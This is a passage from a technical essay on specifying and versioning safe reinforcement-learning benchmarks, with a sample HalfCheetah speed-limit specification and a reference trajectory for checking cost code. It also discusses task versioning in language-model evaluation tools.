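Reward is more informative because a higher threshold lets the robot run faster, but it wouldn't reveal a small error. Safety-Gymnasium's old and new thresholds for Ant differ by 0.048 m/s. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that runs just below the limit would earn about 48 points more under the new threshold, or 1.6% of 3,000 points. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide that difference.

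Because the test uses only one algorithm and one robot, it also can't show whether the two versions rank algorithms the same way, or whether the difference in contact physics matters more for a less stable robot such as Hopper. A stronger test would run unconstrained PPO and at least two constrained algorithms on several robots, with a threshold set in advance for how large a difference counts as a mismatch.

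### Versioned tasks for language models

Some language model evaluations already version more than the environment. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, maintained by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is a program that runs models on many standard tests. Each task's configuration covers the questions, the prompt and the scoring, and includes a version number that the program prints next to the score. Contributors are supposed to raise the number when they make a change that could affect results, such as fixing a scoring bug.

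Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that the UK AI Security Institute helped create, also versions its tasks. It distinguishes changes that make scores incomparable from changes that affect only how people run a test.

Safety tests for language models also have hidden settings. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared methods of getting models to comply with harmful requests. Researchers usually report the share of requests for which a method succeeds. *HarmBench* found that this success rate could change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model was allowed to generate, which earlier papers hadn't standardised. *HarmBench* fixes the number at 512.

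Response length matters here much as episode length does in a speed-limit task. A longer response or episode gives the model or robot more time to do something harmful, so it may look less safe even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

### A specification for one speed-limit task

A complete specification for a HalfCheetah task could fit on one page. The following example is only an illustration, and its name is invented.

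| Field | Setting |
|---|---|
| Name | CheetahSpeedLimit-v1 |
| Robot and software | HalfCheetah-v5 with default options, Gymnasium 1.0.0, MuJoCo 2.3.3 |
| Start of an episode | The default random starting position and velocity |
| Observations | The 17 default numbers |
| Actions | Six torques, clipped to between −1 and 1 before the reward calculation |
| Reward | Forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared clipped actions |
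| Measure of speed | Absolute value of the average velocity along the x-axis during the step |
| Cost function | 1 if speed is strictly above the threshold, otherwise 0 |
| Speed threshold | 3.2096 m/s |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps, with the time limit not treated as a real ending |
| Early termination | None |
| Cost limits | 5, 25 and 400 per episode, with separate training runs for each |
| Discounting | Free choice in training, which the paper must report; none in scoring |
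| Training budget | 10 million steps per run |
| Tuning | At most 50 trial runs per algorithm and cost limit, with seeds that the final runs don't use |
| Final runs | 20 seeds per algorithm and cost limit |
| Evaluation | 100 episodes of each final policy, without exploration noise |
| Rule for "safe" | Safe if the whole 95% confidence interval for mean cost is at or below the limit, unsafe if the whole interval is above it, otherwise undecided |

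The speed threshold is Safety-Gymnasium's current value, copied as a fixed number so that nobody has to recreate the PPO agent behind it. The cost limits of 5 and 400 are those Spoor and colleagues recommend for HalfCheetah, and the limit of 25 allows comparison with earlier papers. The "undecided" category covers results such as FOCOPS's on HalfCheetah, where the confidence interval for cost included the limit.

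The rule on discounting follows Castro's recommendation that papers state the discount factors they use in training and in evaluation. Algorithms can train with different factors, but the evaluation should use the same one for all of them.

#### A reference trajectory

Even with a table like this, a programmer can make a mistake. The specification should therefore include a reference trajectory, a list of velocities and actions whose correct total cost and reward are known. The programmer passes the list directly to the reward and cost functions and checks the totals.

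| Steps | Velocity (m/s) | Cost per step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 201–500 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 501–600 | 3.2096 | 0 | 0 |
| 601–620 | 3.2097 | 1 | 20 |
| 621–625 | −4.0 | 1 | 5 |
| 626–1,000 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

On every step, the agent requests a torque of 2 for each of the six joints, which the program should clip to 1. The velocities add up to 2,215.2 and the action penalty is 0.6 per step, so the correct total reward is 1,615.2. The correct total cost is 25.

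Each block of steps tests for a different mistake, and the wrong total usually identifies it.

| Mistake | Wrong result |
|---|---|
| Counting a speed equal to the threshold as unsafe | Cost of 125 |
| Ignoring backward movement | Cost of 20 |
| Rounding the threshold to 3.21 | Cost of 5 |
| Using Safety-Gymnasium's old threshold of 2.8795 | Cost of 425 |
| Using a hinge cost | Cost of 3.95 |
| Discounting cost at 0.99 | Cost of 0.05 |
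| Calculating the action penalty before clipping | Reward of −184.8 |

The total cost equals one of the cost limits on purpose. Under the usual definition of a CMDP, a policy with a cost of exactly 25 meets a limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues require a cost below 25, so the same policy would fail under their rule. Average costs rarely equal the limit exactly, but a specification should still state whether a cost equal to the limit is allowed.

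No real robot could change speed this abruptly, so the trajectory tests the scoring code and not the physics. A second file could contain a starting state, a short series of actions and the positions that the specified software produces. A correct installation should reproduce those positions almost exactly. A port to another simulator probably won't, because small differences in how feet touch the ground grow over time. Checking a port would require comparing trained agents, as was done for CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium.

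#### Tasks with a known best policy

*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) goes further by publishing tasks together with their best possible policies. Ouerdane and colleagues first choose a policy and a value function $V$, then construct a task for which that policy is provably the best. Researchers normally define the task first and then search for a good policy.

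Anyone can check the result. Let $\ell(s,a)$ be the loss for taking action $a$ in state $s$, where lower is better, and let $s'$ be the next state. The check uses the quantity

$$\mathcal{R}_V(s,a) = \ell(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] - V(s)$$

The chosen policy is optimal if this quantity is zero for the policy's action in every state and never negative for any other action. Each task comes with a record of the largest error this check found and the states it covered.

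A known optimum would help researchers interpret puzzling results such as P3O's higher reward under a stricter speed limit on CRAX's Humanoid task, because they could measure how far P3O was from the best policy at each limit. But the method of Ouerdane and colleagues combines everything into a single loss, so researchers would have to extend it to problems with a separate cost and cost limit. It also can't supply the best policy for an existing robot like HalfCheetah.

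### Objections to standard tasks

#### Researchers will overfit to them

If everyone uses the same robot, threshold and limit, researchers may end up with algorithms that work only in that setup. Brockman and colleagues raised this concern when they introduced Gym. In image recognition, organisers can hide the test images, but reinforcement learning researchers usually train and test on the same public task. In Gym's early days, the team asked users to publish their code and a description of their method so that others could judge whether the method was overfitted.

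The choice of tasks can also change which algorithm performs best. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on different groups of Atari games and found that their ranking could change dramatically from one group to another. He recommends tuning algorithms on one set of tasks and comparing them on a different one, much as Machado and colleagues did.

A specification can reduce the problem by fixing a range instead of a single value, such as speed thresholds between 2.5 and 4.0 m/s. Researchers would tune their algorithms on a few public thresholds and then freeze their settings. Someone else would randomly draw the thresholds for the final comparison. The task would still have an exact definition, but an algorithm couldn't win by being tuned to a single threshold. Ouerdane and colleagues similarly generate families of tasks to test whether a method still works when the task varies.

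Evaluating over ranges takes more training runs. With ten thresholds, three cost limits and 20 seeds, each algorithm would need 600 final runs. This is feasible on a fast simulator. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation of hundreds of runs in two weeks on a single graphics processor. They estimate that the same evaluation would have taken almost a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

#### Versions divide the record

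Each new version makes older results harder to use. An algorithm with a score on v1 has no score on v2 until somebody reruns it, and few researchers want to spend time on other people's methods. A project that frequently fixes bugs could end up with many versions and few results for each.

However, changing a task without changing its version number also makes old and new results incomparable, and readers don't know which results are affected. For this reason, readers of Meta-World results compared scores from two different reward functions. In response, McLean and colleagues kept both sets of rewards in the new release and let users choose between them, instead of designing a third. They also ran the same methods on both, so readers can relate the old results to the new ones.

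For speed-limit tasks, researchers could also publish the robot's speed at every step of their evaluation episodes, so that anyone could calculate the cost under a different threshold. This would show which old results are still roughly valid and which need new runs, though it wouldn't replace retraining.

#### Maintainers leave

Research software often depends on very few people to maintain it. In an early count for Safety-Gymnasium, one contributor had made 37 of the 65 changes to the code.

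Old versions can also disappear. McLean and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results of PCGrad, one of the methods they tested on Meta-World. They think the original experiments probably used a version of the benchmark that no longer exists.

An organisation with several maintainers can help keep old tasks available. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium-robotics* shows that the old v2 and v3 MuJoCo tasks moved to a separate package instead of being deleted. But the first release with those tasks requires Gymnasium 1.2 or later, while Safety-Gymnasium requires exactly 0.26.3, so a researcher can't install both in the same software environment.

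A written specification and a reference trajectory offer better protection because they don't depend on any particular package. If Safety-Gymnasium stopped working, a programmer could rebuild its speed limits from the published thresholds and check the cost function in minutes. Reproducing the physics would be harder, so maintainers should also archive a complete copy of the software.

#### A precise task can still be a poor measure of safety

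The most serious objection is that even a perfect definition of "HalfCheetah with a speed limit" wouldn't make it a good test of safety. The Farama Foundation acknowledges that the robot models date from around 2012 and aren't realistic, and every version since has used essentially the same ones. The speed threshold comes from a PPO agent, not from any knowledge of what speed is dangerous. Castro argues that benchmarks should ideally come from outside reinforcement learning, as Atari games did, so that researchers don't shape them to suit their own methods. The speed-limit tasks clearly came from within the field.

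Voelcker and colleagues point out that the two standard versions of Hopper rank algorithms differently, and that nobody has established what wider group of problems either version represents. Standardising on one of them would make results consistent but no more meaningful. It could do harm if researchers then treated the official task as a measure of safety in general.

Versioning can't solve this problem, but it makes it easier to study. For speed limits, researchers could rank several constrained algorithms on HalfCheetah and check whether the ranking holds for a realistic robot with a limit based on an actual safety requirement. Gymnasium's v5 tasks can already load models of real robots. If the rankings differed, exact specifications would let other groups repeat the comparison and find which difference between the tasks was responsible.
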